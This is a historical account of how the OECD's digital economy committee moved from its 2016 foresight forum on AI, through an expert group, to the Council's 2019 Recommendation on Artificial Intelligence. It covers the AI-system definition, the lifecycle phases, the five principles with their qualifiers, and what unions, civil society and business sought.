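# How the OECD's digital economy committee took up artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

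## The committee and its first two events on AI, 2016 and 2017

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly rich democracies. It had 35 members in 2017 and 36 by May 2019. Governments use it to compare their policies, collect comparable statistics and occasionally agree on a standard, but it has no power to tax or to license products. Most of this work happens in committees, where officials from national ministries sit as delegates and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, organises the meetings and drafts the papers. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, deals with computing and communications.

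An OECD committee can negotiate a draft standard but cannot adopt it in the OECD's name. It sends the draft to the Council, where every member country has an ambassador and decisions need general agreement. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council can take Decisions, which bind members legally, or make Recommendations, which do not. Governments that sign up to a Recommendation make a political commitment to bring their policies into line with it. The responsible committee reports on their progress, but no court can hold them to the commitment. Countries outside the OECD may sign up too, and the OECD calls any country that has signed up an Adherent.

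When governments and campaigners talked about AI, both pointed to the OECD's Privacy Guidelines as the precedent. The OECD Council adopted the Guidelines as a Recommendation in September 1980. European countries had begun to pass data protection laws, and others, especially the United States, feared that these would restrict the flow of data across borders. In response, the Guidelines set out eight short principles: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. These were broad enough for countries with quite different legal traditions to write into their own law, and many did. The Guidelines were therefore a model for anyone who wanted international rules for AI without negotiating a treaty, and one of CDEP's own working parties was still responsible for privacy.

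### How AI reached the agenda

Since 2005 the OECD had run Technology Foresight Forums, at which outside speakers briefed delegates on a new technology. Earlier forums covered cloud computing in 2009, big data in 2012 and the internet of things in 2014. For 2016 the delegates chose artificial intelligence. On its event page, the OECD explained that a program had just beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which experts had thought was at least ten years away, and that AI had already spread widely, above all in finance. It also acknowledged "strong support" from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, thanked the ministry in his welcome to the forum for encouraging the OECD to look at AI policy, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017).

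The ministry had been pressing the subject since the spring. On 29 and 30 April 2016 Japan hosted the information and communications ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at Takamatsu. It was the first such meeting in about twenty years, according to Kagawa Prefecture's *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の開催結果*, the host region's report on the event. The Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 countries bring stakeholders together to discuss the social, economic, ethical and legal issues of "AI networking", the ministry's term for AI systems that connect to and coordinate with one another, and that they work out principles for AI development. As a basis for discussion her ministry handed round eight draft principles. The English text is in the 人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議's *国際的な議論等諸外国の動向* (2018), a briefing for a Japanese Cabinet Office council on AI principles. In substance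 the eight were:

1. Transparency: people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
2. User assistance: the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: humans can control the system.
4. Security: the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users or third parties.
6. Privacy: the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
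7. Ethics: researchers and developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders.

The handout named the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as reference points, and the forum summary also gives the Privacy Guidelines as the model. The Japanese draft resembles the Privacy Guidelines mostly in form, as a short list of general principles with no means of enforcement. Of its eight headings, only accountability has the same name in both lists, though security nearly does. The Privacy Guidelines are addressed to whoever controls personal data, while the draft was addressed to the people who research and build AI and contained little for those who would later use it.

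Accounts differ on how much the G7 had agreed to. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides on the ministry's work, wrote that the participating countries accepted Takaichi's proposal to begin a discussion. Susumu Hirano, a dean at Chuo University who sat on the ministry's expert panel, gave a stronger account, in which Takaichi announced the principles and won approval for them. The ministers' joint declaration was more general than either account. In the OECD's paraphrase, the ministers promised to support research in areas including AI and asked that policy frameworks take account of the wider social and economic implications. The safest reading is that the other six governments were willing to talk about principles but had not endorsed these eight.

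### The forum of 17 November 2016

The forum lasted half a day. In *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, his report to the ministry, Hirano (2016) wrote that some of the audience had to stand, although he had heard that such meetings usually have empty seats. The programme had eleven invited speakers, none of them from a trade union. Yves Demazeau came from the French national research centre, CNRS, and Joanna Bryson from the University of Bath. Olivier Ezratty was a consultant, and Cyrus Hodes represented the Future Society, a think tank at Harvard's Kennedy School. IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each sent a member of their policy staff. The remaining three speakers were Japanese: Hirano, Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University and, by video link from Tokyo, Yuko Harayama of the Cabinet Office.

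The organisers had meant to limit the discussion to "applied AI", systems for a specific task, and to leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine as broadly intelligent as a person. Several participants raised AGI anyway, arguing that policymakers could not ignore the possibility. Kurosaka's slides on the ministry's studies listed loss of human control in a table of risks.

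Bryson called AGI a myth. She argued that possible sequences of actions multiply so fast that no agent can search through them all. People cope because they pass on the solutions they find, and machine learning works because it mines those solutions from human culture. Engineers also give each system an architecture that limits it to the knowledge and actions that make sense for its purpose. This is a good argument against a machine of unlimited intelligence but a weaker one against a machine that matches people's general intelligence, because on Bryson's own account human minds face the same explosion of possibilities and handle it in a way that machines can too. But she also told the audience that advanced AI had already arrived and that there were few limits to what it would be able to do.

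Transparency was one of the strongest themes of the day. Participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to challenge both the inference and the resulting decision, especially where a system made decisions about people or ran critical infrastructure. They disagreed about how much transparency was possible. Lynette Webb of Google said that there was a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well anyone could understand it. Kurosaka, starting from the premise that AI is unpredictable, proposed "reasonable transparency", meaning that users and experts would work out together what a system does in ordinary and extraordinary conditions. Others wanted to replace the word with "explainability" or "understandability", since machine-generated code was fast becoming too complex for humans to decode. A duty to explain would oblige a bank to give a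 rejected borrower reasons, which the borrower could not get from reading the bank's software, even if all of it were published.

Forecasts about jobs varied widely, as Ezratty pointed out. He expected repetitive work to go first, and his examples ranged from cashiers and drivers to accountants and doctors. Hodes left open whether the outcome would be creative destruction or mass unemployment, and raised the idea of a universal income. Bryson doubted that AI would cause unemployment, because people who earn money spend it and so create other work. She expected AI to narrow the differences between workers, let employers hire less skilled people and make inequality worse, so that redistribution would become the largest issue. Speakers also worried that the gains would go to a few companies and governments with the data and money to dominate the field, and that workers in developing countries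 would bear a disproportionate share of the losses. Google replied that it gives away its machine learning software, but this helps competitors who lack tools much more than those who lack data, which was the problem speakers had raised.

A few participants suggested that it might be necessary to prohibit certain applications, such as autonomous weapons, and a few thought that AI that simulates emotions might need special safeguards. Bryson recommended the robotics principles of the EPSRC, a British research council, under which nobody should design robots as weapons and every robot should have a clear legal owner. She opposed giving robots legal personality because companies could use it to avoid liability and tax.

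Ethics and the laws that codify it are largely national, which posed a difficulty for international principles that the forum did not resolve. Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft said that Europeans tend to discuss AI in terms of privacy and fundamental rights, while people elsewhere talk about, for example, discrimination. Participants still encouraged the OECD to develop general guidelines.

Hirano presented the eight principles during this discussion, in a talk that the organisers had asked him to keep under ten minutes. He applied them to a version of the trolley problem, in which a driverless car must either minimise casualties or protect its own passengers, and used the case to argue for transparency in particular. He thought the audience mostly favoured the Japanese proposal and cared most about transparency, ethics and controllability. His account deserves somewhat less weight because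 he was reporting to the proposal's sponsor, but the official summary also lists transparency and human-centred design among the main themes.

Anne Carblanc, head of the OECD's digital economy policy division, closed by saying that the OECD would do analytical work on AI in 2017 and convene a discussion with all stakeholders that September. If CDEP's members agreed, it could then consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. According to the summary, she named work in Japan, the United States and Britain, along with private initiatives, as the material to build on. According to Hirano's notes, she named only the Japanese proposal, and also said that CDEP would take the matter up in November 2017, after a symposium held jointly with Japan, and would move towards a Recommendation only if countries responded well.

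### The G7's request and the conference of October 2017

The G7 ministers took up AI again at Turin on 25 and 26 September 2017. Their declaration referred to a shared "vision of human-centric A.I.", and an annex listed topics for study and debate, including jobs, accountability, transparency, privacy and safety. The annex also cited Japan's draft guidelines as an example of current work. It said that the ministers looked forward to further multi-stakeholder dialogue with the OECD's support, according to the Japanese translation reproduced by Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI (人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議). A month later, in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence*, Deputy Secretary-General Douglas Frantz called this a mandate. The Secretariat could now cite the ministers' support, but "mandate" is a generous reading of one sentence in an annex, which asked for dialogue and didn't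 mention the OECD drafting principles.

The OECD and the Japanese ministry jointly hosted the conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in Paris on 26 and 27 October. About 300 people attended, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際的な議論及び海外の議論の動向* (2017), and more than 40 spoke. The ten sessions began with the state of research and uses in cities, space and science, then covered government policy, jobs, privacy and security, liability, and transparency and ethics. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer, opened the conference by video. Kasparov (2017) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the machine takeover of labour is "nothing less than the history of human civilization", and he welcomed it.

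A week later, however, Mari Kiviniemi, another Deputy Secretary-General, told an audience that the future of work had been very high on the agenda and that people tended to be very worried about it. The evidence presented did not settle whether they should be. *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, an account by Zahn, a former OECD consultant, reported that current statistics supported both optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. Speakers from universities and companies stressed that AI at this stage mostly assisted workers and seldom replaced them.

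Company representatives also warned policymakers against writing rules for science fiction when existing systems still struggled to interpret a street scene or a spoken request. TUAC (2017), the advisory committee through which trade unions deal with the OECD, also wrote in its briefing on the conference that general AI was still far off and that the systems in use were narrow ones, such as translation and predictive analytics. But it argued that these systems already threatened jobs and could discriminate, and that regulation was not keeping up. It called for any productivity gains to be shared fairly and for "just transition" principles, a union idea from climate policy under which governments and employers protect workers through an economic upheaval. It warned that the public would not accept radical disruption "led by a few".

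Some researchers thought that design could provide part of the remedy. Engineers usually build an AI system to optimise an objective fixed in advance, and if they specify it badly, the system will efficiently pursue the wrong goal. Zahn described an alternative from the conference called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The system starts out uncertain about what people want, infers their preferences from how they react to different outcomes, and acts on those preferences. Another speaker presented the principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, as a ready-made text.

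On liability, the speakers asked who is responsible for a machine's decision and whether existing arrangements such as insurance could absorb the new risks. They disagreed most widely in the session on transparency, oversight and ethics. According to the ministry's record, some speakers wanted only further discussion, some wanted soft law (agreed norms without legal sanction) and some wanted government regulation. A Council Recommendation falls in the middle of that range, which may help explain why it could attract people from either side.

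This time the advisory bodies representing business (BIAC), unions (TUAC), civil society (CSISAC) and the internet technical community (ITAC) all spoke in the closing session. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, spoke for civil society. According to CSISAC (2017), he argued that AI could deepen polarisation and inequality, that algorithmic transparency was the way to keep it democratically accountable, and that the OECD should draw up a comprehensive policy framework comparable to the Privacy Guidelines. Japan had used the same analogy in 2016 to support principles for developers, but Rotenberg wanted a good deal more. Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC called for human control over AI development and raised market concentration and the ownership of data. ITAC was more reserved about openness, observing that open access would not always be possible,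 and suggested standards and certification for algorithms.

Frantz summed up by citing a "consensus on the need for a broad base conversation with many stakeholders". The OECD's *AI* conference summary is somewhat firmer, reporting broad agreement among speakers that the speed of AI development called for national and international policy frameworks. Neither summary specifies what a framework should contain. OECD staff were equally general in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), slides for a meeting of parliamentarians. Their key findings from the two events were that AI was transforming the economy and society more deeply and quickly than expected, and that governments should move fast as well.

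### Back to the committee

CDEP met on 21 and 22 November 2017, less than a month after the conference. Karine Perset and Nobuhisa Nishigata of the Secretariat reported on the conference and proposed what to do next. Members agreed that the Secretariat would write an analytical report for the next meeting, in May 2018, and that work towards a Council Recommendation would begin in 2019 or later, subject to members' wishes. The Japanese ministry added that this was agreement on a direction only, and that CDEP would have to make a new decision, in November 2018 at the earliest, before anyone drafted a Recommendation.

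The conference took place a month later than in Carblanc's timetable, and the committee discussed AI in the month that Hirano had noted. The rest of the timetable had slipped. The OECD had covered AI in its *Digital Economy Outlook* for 2017, but Perset told a panel in December 2017 that the dedicated analysis would start only in early 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018). Drafting, which Carblanc had thought possible during 2018, was now at least a year further off.

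The ministry's record of the November meeting is also a rare account of what individual governments wanted. Twelve members spoke in support of the Secretariat's plan: Japan, Italy, Norway, Denmark, Britain, Mexico, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain and the European Union. The United States and France are not on the list, but that does not mean they opposed the plan. Britain and Canada wanted to limit the work to transparency, trustworthiness and ethics. The Netherlands wanted to add data access and sharing, and Norway asked for a deeper discussion of ethics, privacy and data.

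Japan had done the most to bring AI to the OECD, but it now also urged restraint. Its delegates presented the draft guidelines but cautioned that these were not the Japanese government's settled view. They also insisted that a Recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that would discourage AI development. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, so the delegates must have been worried about the content and about what governments might later build on it.

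OECD officials spoke cautiously in public for the next few months. On 20 December 2017, the OECD and the ministry ran a session in Geneva at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, under the same title as the Paris conference. Perset said there that CDEP might work on a high-level, non-binding framework to help governments make policy. According to the session report, IGF's *AI* (2017), the participants went further. They agreed on the need for AI principles with the support of governments, civil society, companies and researchers, and they wanted those principles to have practical application.

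Outside support grew over the spring. G7 innovation ministers, meeting in Montreal in March 2018, again looked to the OECD to support a dialogue on AI. In April, business federations from the G7 countries discussed calling on governments to back OECD-led analysis of AI and demanding solid evidence and sustained consultation with business before any regulation. On 8 May, Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI (人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議) still listed a draft of the analytical report for CDEP's meeting the following week and discussion of a Recommendation only for November. When the committee met, it moved ahead of that schedule by deciding to convene a group of experts.

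## The expert group that scoped the principles, 2018 to 2019

In May 2018, CDEP gave the experts the task to "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI", with a draft Council Recommendation to follow in 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Secretariat wrote that note once it knew the outcome, which was less certain at the time. The group had met once by 10 October 2018, but Perset and Nishigata's slides for parliamentarians of that date still had a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI". This fits the timetable of November 2017, under which CDEP would decide about drafting in November 2018 at the earliest. Commissioning principles first allowed the committee to prepare the content of a Recommendation before its members had committed to one.

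The group, known as AIGO, was informal and temporary. The acronym now belongs to an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. CDEP created that body in 2022 out of a later informal group that had worked on national AI policies, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its AI experts.

### Who sat on it

Government delegations and the advisory bodies nominated most of the experts, and the Secretariat invited the rest. The OECD's list of participants names 55 members:

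| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Internet technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister of science and ICT, chaired the group as well as CDEP. Governments filled more than half of the seats, though not always with officials. Japan sent two professors, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Hirano, who had presented the Japanese principles at the 2016 forum. Twenty of the OECD's 36 members had someone in the group, but Italy, Norway and Spain did not, although all three had supported the work in November 2017.

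Three countries outside the OECD took part. Russia had two members, Singapore had one, and the United Arab Emirates sent Cyrus Hodes, another speaker from the 2016 forum, who was by then advising the country's AI minister. China had no members, although Perset and Nishigata's slides listed it right after the United States among the places receiving most of the private investment in AI start-ups. The group therefore lacked the perspective of one of the countries where its principles would matter most.

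BIAC's four members came from IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, the same companies that had sent speakers in 2016. Several of the invited experts also worked in industry, including Verity Harding of DeepMind, the Alphabet laboratory that built the Go program. Other invited experts included Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco; researchers from MIT and Harvard; an official from UNESCO; and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. Rotenberg and Byhovskaya, who had spoken for civil society and the unions at the 2017 conference, now had seats.

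### Four meetings

The group met four times in under five months. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the first meeting took place in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, and the experts were to contribute to the scope and content of the principles. TUAC expected the principles to cover democratic and social values, operational requirements for AI systems, and guidelines for government policy. The October slides have the same three parts, with well-being, transparency and accountability among the general principles, the design, development and operation of AI under the operational ones, and innovation and access to data under policy. The broad shape of the text was therefore fixed early, whether the Secretariat brought this outline to the first meeting or the experts settled on it there.

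The group held its second meeting in November, again in Paris, and set up two subgroups, one to describe what an AI system is and the other to describe its lifecycle. Eight people from outside the main group helped the subgroups, including Wael Diab, who chaired the AI committee of ISO, the international standards organisation.

MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative hosted the third meeting in January 2019, back to back with a public conference, the MIT AI Policy Congress, which had panels on transport, labour, healthcare, criminal justice and defence. The Michael Dukakis Institute (2019), summarising a *New York Times* report on the three days, wrote that policymakers wanted AI to flourish and hoped to reach a coherent policy by the summer. Daniel Weitzner, a former adviser to President Obama, told the gathering that people would trust AI only if government played a role. His argument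 connects the two aims in the group's brief, "trust in" AI and "adoption of" AI, which could easily have conflicted. On this view, rules help companies to sell AI because customers are wary of a technology that nobody oversees.

The UAE's AI ministry hosted the last meeting in Dubai, over a day and a half on 8 and 9 February, just before the World Government Summit. Juárez Mojica (2019), a member of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, wrote in his report to the regulator, *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica, respecto a su participación*, that the experts reviewed the text and its structure exhaustively and then approved it "in general". They also received the first subgroup's definition of AI, with diagrams, to go into an annex.

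### What is an AI system?

OECD staff had been using a looser definition. In the October slides, AI meant giving systems "cognitive functions" that let them act appropriately and with foresight in their environment. A lawyer applying that definition would have to work out what counts as cognitive. Juárez Mojica and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, moderated the subgroup that replaced the definition.

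According to *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the 2019 book in which the OECD Secretariat published its analytical work, they wanted a description of an AI system that laypeople could understand and experts would accept, that favoured no particular technique, and that would hold in both the short and long term. They started from the idea of an intelligent agent in a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the simplest version, an AI system has three elements. Sensors collect data from an environment. Operational logic turns the data into a prediction, recommendation or decision that serves a given set of objectives. Actuators then change the environment. The environment may be physical, social or virtual. The system can usually detect only part of a physical or social environment, but it can generally detect all of a virtual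 one, such as a board game.

A second diagram shows the operational logic in more detail. Its central element is the model, a representation of how some part of the environment works. Model building produces the model from data, expert knowledge or both. Model interpretation, or inference, uses the finished model to get an answer.

One of the book's examples is a system for scoring loan applicants. Its environment includes borrowers and whether they repay. The inputs are records of past borrowers, which come from machines, and a set of rules, which comes from people. Model building turns these into a model, such as a statistical formula that relates a borrower's profile to the likelihood of repayment. Inference applies the formula to a new applicant's details to produce a score, which is a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan. The actuator that acts on this recommendation could be another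 program or a loan officer, because the group allowed sensors and actuators to be either machines or humans. A system that only advises a human can therefore still count as AI.

Separating building a model from inference is useful for policy because problems can arise in either, and they need different remedies. A bank might train its model on records that underrepresent some group of borrowers, or it might apply a sound model to people for whom it was never meant. Explanation belongs mainly to inference, and the OECD conceded that explaining why a model gave a particular recommendation is sometimes possible and sometimes almost impossible.

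The description favours no technique, which has the drawback of making it broad. It allows for models that people build by hand from expert knowledge, so a points table that bank staff drew up decades ago would probably qualify once a computer applied it. This breadth does little harm in general principles, but a legislator who borrowed the description for a binding law would have to decide how much ordinary software to regulate. A system's objective is also not always obvious. The book gives the credit scorer's objective as creditworthiness, whereas the OECD's shorter explanation, *How artificial intelligence works*, gives it as approving or denying a loan.

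### The lifecycle

Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, the French computer science institute, moderated the other subgroup. It divided the life of an AI system into four phases. For a bank that wants a credit-scoring system, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Design, data and models.** The bank sets out the system's purpose, assumptions and requirements, and perhaps builds a prototype. It collects and cleans its loan records, checks that they are complete, and documents how the dataset came about and what it is for. It chooses a model, trains it and calibrates it. The order of these activities can vary.
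2. **Verification and validation.** The bank runs the model, tests its performance in several respects and tunes it.
3. **Deployment.** The bank tries the system out in a pilot, checks that it works with older software and complies with regulation, reorganises the work of its staff and finds out how users get on with it.
4. **Operation and monitoring.** The bank runs the system and keeps assessing its recommendations and effects, including unintended ones, against its objectives and ethical considerations. If it finds a problem it goes back to an earlier phase, or it retires the system.

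Much of this lifecycle applies to any software. The subgroup thought AI systems differed because data, and models that depend on data, are central to them. Some machine learning systems also keep changing in use. The OECD stressed that the lifecycle was neither a new technical standard nor a set of instructions.

However, it covered more people than the Japanese draft of 2016, which was addressed to researchers and developers. A bank that buys a scoring system from a supplier does no research, but it is responsible for most of phases three and four. Japan's ministry had also been widening its audience. Slides published by JPNIC (2025), Japan's internet registry, show two of the ministry's drafts as input to the expert group: the development guidelines of July 2017 and a set of principles for the use of AI from August 2018.

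### What unions, civil society and business wanted

TUAC complained after the first meeting that many proposals on AI's social effects "start and end with education and training", and that some debates left out collective bargaining and funds for a just transition. It wanted governments to pay for strategies to help workers keep or change their jobs when AI altered their tasks, and unions to help run the training. It also wanted humans to remain in command of AI, with a right to an explanation, and said nobody should ever "humanise" a robot or an AI system. It called for audits of machine learning for bias and security risks, privacy impact assessments, compulsory simulation and validation when developers test AI, and more public research, because public laboratories lacked the resources that companies had for long-term goals.

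Some of these demands suited a Recommendation better than others. Governments can promise in general terms to support workers through a transition, but compulsory testing needs a law and somebody to enforce it. Japan, for one, had already objected to regulation that would discourage AI development.

Civil society went further and asked for prohibitions. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, a speech at the OECD on 19 November, Rotenberg (2018) spoke of "red lines" that AI policy should not cross whatever the promised benefits. He offered the OECD the Universal Guidelines for AI, which the Public Voice, a project of his organisation EPIC, had published in October. More than 50 non-governmental organisations and 200 experts had endorsed the guidelines, among them the American Association for the Advancement of Science and Kasparov. Many of the provisions dealt with the familiar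 topics of fairness, accountability and transparency. Others would forbid secret profiles of people and require operators to terminate any system that humans could no longer control.

Rotenberg considered a ban on "unitary scoring" by national governments the most important of the guidelines. Unitary scoring means giving each citizen a single, general-purpose score, and his example was social credit in China. He wanted the OECD to act quickly because the technology made such scoring tempting and AI systems would become harder to assess and control as more institutions relied on them. This is a reasonable case for deciding early, before any ministry has a system to defend. But an OECD ban could not have restrained China, which was not a member. It would mainly have been a promise by other governments not to adopt such scoring, and a Recommendation could not have forced them to keep it.

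Business made fewer specific demands in public. In April 2018 the G7 business federations had discussed a position that was largely a request for restraint, and non-binding principles already met much of it. USCIB, an American business federation that works through BIAC, wrote in 2019 that the experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. USCIB had an interest in telling its members this, and it named no provision that the experts had changed. The claim is still plausible, because the companies had twice as many seats as the unions and knew better than most other members of the group what developers could deliver.

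### The final paper

The group called its paper *Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI* and described it in the subtitle as a proposal. The OECD released it as *Scoping the OECD AI principles* after the Council had adopted the Recommendation. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the group produced principles for trustworthy AI and matters for governments to take up in national policy and international cooperation. The October outline also had a separate set of operational principles. The ministry's summary does not list one, so the experts had probably merged these with the general principles. The paper also contained the description of an AI system and the lifecycle.

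The approval in Dubai was not binding. Juárez Mojica expected the final version and its annexes to go formally to the OECD Council for discussion and possible approval, but CDEP first used the paper to write its own draft Recommendation, in consultation with other OECD bodies, and sent that draft to the Council. Later descriptions of the group's role are consistent with this. According to the OECD's abstract for the published paper, the work "informed" the draft. Two of the group's members worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* explains that the OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the principles.

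The expert group and the committee had people in common. Min chaired both, the advisory bodies took part in both, and the Secretariat invited Dixon to CDEP's meetings as well, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019). But in the expert group a union official or a company's policy director could help approve a text, whereas in CDEP only governments decided. Any of those governments could reopen a point that the experts had settled, even if it had sent nobody to the expert group.

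## The Recommendation of May 2019

The experts approved their paper on 9 February 2019. Over the next five weeks or so, delegates turned it into a legal text and consulted other OECD bodies, which the OECD's background note does not list. CDEP approved the final draft of the Recommendation at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March and sent it to the Council. The committee's recent regular meetings had been in May and November, and waiting for the next one would probably have meant missing the Council's annual meeting of ministers on 22 and 23 May, whose theme in 2019 was the digital transition.

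Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. The OECD (2019) listed 42 signatories in its announcement: the 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None of those six had sent anyone to the expert group. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were the only non-members that had, and they did not sign. Neither did China or any African country. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* pointed out that some EU members were also missing, among them Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia. These countries did not belong to the OECD, though the European Commission backed the principles.

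OECD members that do not intend to carry out a Recommendation usually abstain when the Council adopts it. All 36 members signed this one, so each accepted at least the expectation that it would do its utmost to implement the Recommendation.

### Who counts as an AI actor

The Council defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for a set of human-defined objectives. It added that such systems have varying levels of autonomy. This definition is as broad as the experts' description but omits the sensors, actuators and models.

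The Council also kept the experts' four lifecycle phases and used them to define the people involved. AI actors are those who play an active role in the lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. Stakeholders are all those involved in or affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly. In the credit-scoring example, the bank and the supplier of its software are AI actors, while the loan applicant is only a stakeholder.

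This matters because the Council asked different things of governments and of AI actors. It recommended that Adherents "promote and implement" the five principles, and it called on AI actors to do the same according to their roles. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI instruments, describes the Recommendation as addressed to governments and not to individuals. This is correct in that governments made the commitment and no company signed, but most of the conduct the principles describe is that of AI actors, many of them companies. A government can honour its commitment through a law, guidelines or its purchasing rules, and the choice makes a great difference to the bank.

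### The five principles and their qualifiers

| Principle | Who should act | What they should do | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | Pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality and protected natural environments | The outcomes are only examples |
| Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; put safeguards in place, such as "capacity for human determination" | Context and state of the art, for the safeguards only |
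| Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Give people meaningful information about AI systems and their outcomes | Context and state of the art |
| Robustness, security and safety | AI actors | Keep data, processes and decisions traceable; manage risks throughout the lifecycle | Context for both; state of the art for traceability; role and ability to act for risk management |
| Accountability | AI actors | Answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles | Role, context and state of the art |

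The fourth principle also sets a general safety standard, under which systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". The Council did not specify who decides what is unreasonable.

Most of the limits come from two phrases, "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". If the bank's system rejects an applicant, the third principle says that the bank should make her aware that she is dealing with an AI system and help her understand the outcome. The bank should also give her plain information about the factors and logic behind the score, so that she can challenge it. This is one of the most specific duties in the Recommendation, and it covers much of what participants had asked for at the 2016 forum. But if the bank uses a kind of model that nobody can yet explain, it can reply that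 an explanation is beyond the state of the art. The principle does not require the bank to choose a model that it could explain, and it does not establish who would hear the applicant's challenge.

Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant and visiting professor, made several objections of this kind within days of the adoption. The Recommendation says AI actors should "commit to" transparency, which is weaker than requiring them to provide it. The safeguard of human determination requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a bank could have the capacity for human review and never use it. The text also mentions that capacity only as an example of a safeguard, and it is arguably only a suggestion.

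The qualifiers have some merit. A music service does not owe its listeners the explanation that a bank owes a rejected borrower, and the same text has to cover both. The reference to the state of the art can also make a duty stricter over time, because once other banks can explain their scores, a bank can no longer claim that this is not possible. However, no court or regulator applies the Recommendation itself. Unless a government writes a principle into law, each company decides for itself how far the context excuses it from the duty.

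Unlike some other provisions, the duty to respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values applies throughout the AI system's lifecycle regardless of context. It is also the part that adds least for countries whose laws already protect those rights.

### What governments should do

The second half of the Recommendation consists of five recommendations to governments, which should pay special attention to small and medium-sized firms:

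1. **Research and development.** Governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI, including research on its social, legal and ethical implications, and encourage private investment. They should also consider investing in open datasets that are representative and protect privacy.
2. **A digital ecosystem.** They should foster access to the technology, infrastructure and knowledge that AI needs. One suggestion is data trusts, through which people or organisations manage and share data collectively.
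3. **The policy environment.** They should help trustworthy systems to move quickly from research to use, and consider controlled environments for testing them. They should review their regulations and adapt them as appropriate.
4. **Skills and jobs.** They should give people the skills to use AI and take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers.
5. **International co-operation.** They should share knowledge, promote global technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI research and use.

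"Consider", "encourage" and "as appropriate" recur throughout the Recommendation. The third recommendation comes closest to a position on regulation, and the stated purpose of the review it calls for is "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". A government could cite that purpose as easily to remove a rule as to add one. In the preamble the Council noted that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, competition and other matters already applied to AI, that some might need reassessment, and that governments might need to develop new approaches. Countries could therefore sign whether or not they wanted AI legislation.

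The Council assigned the follow-up work to CDEP. The committee was to develop practical guidance and report on its progress by the end of 2019, provide a forum where governments could exchange experience, and improve the measurement of AI policy. It was also to monitor implementation and report to the Council within five years and regularly after that. The Secretariat planned an online AI Policy Observatory to collect national policies. The Council did not provide for inspections or penalties, so the pressure on a government would come from comparison with others.

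### What unions and civil society got

The unions had only two seats in the expert group, but several of their themes are in the final text. The second principle lists internationally recognised labour rights among the values that AI actors should respect. Under the third principle, people should know when they are interacting with an AI system, "including in the workplace". The fourth recommendation to governments mentions training throughout working life, support for displaced workers, workplace safety and job quality, and broad and fair sharing of the benefits. Governments should pursue a fair transition "including through social dialogue", the usual term for talks between employers, unions and governments.

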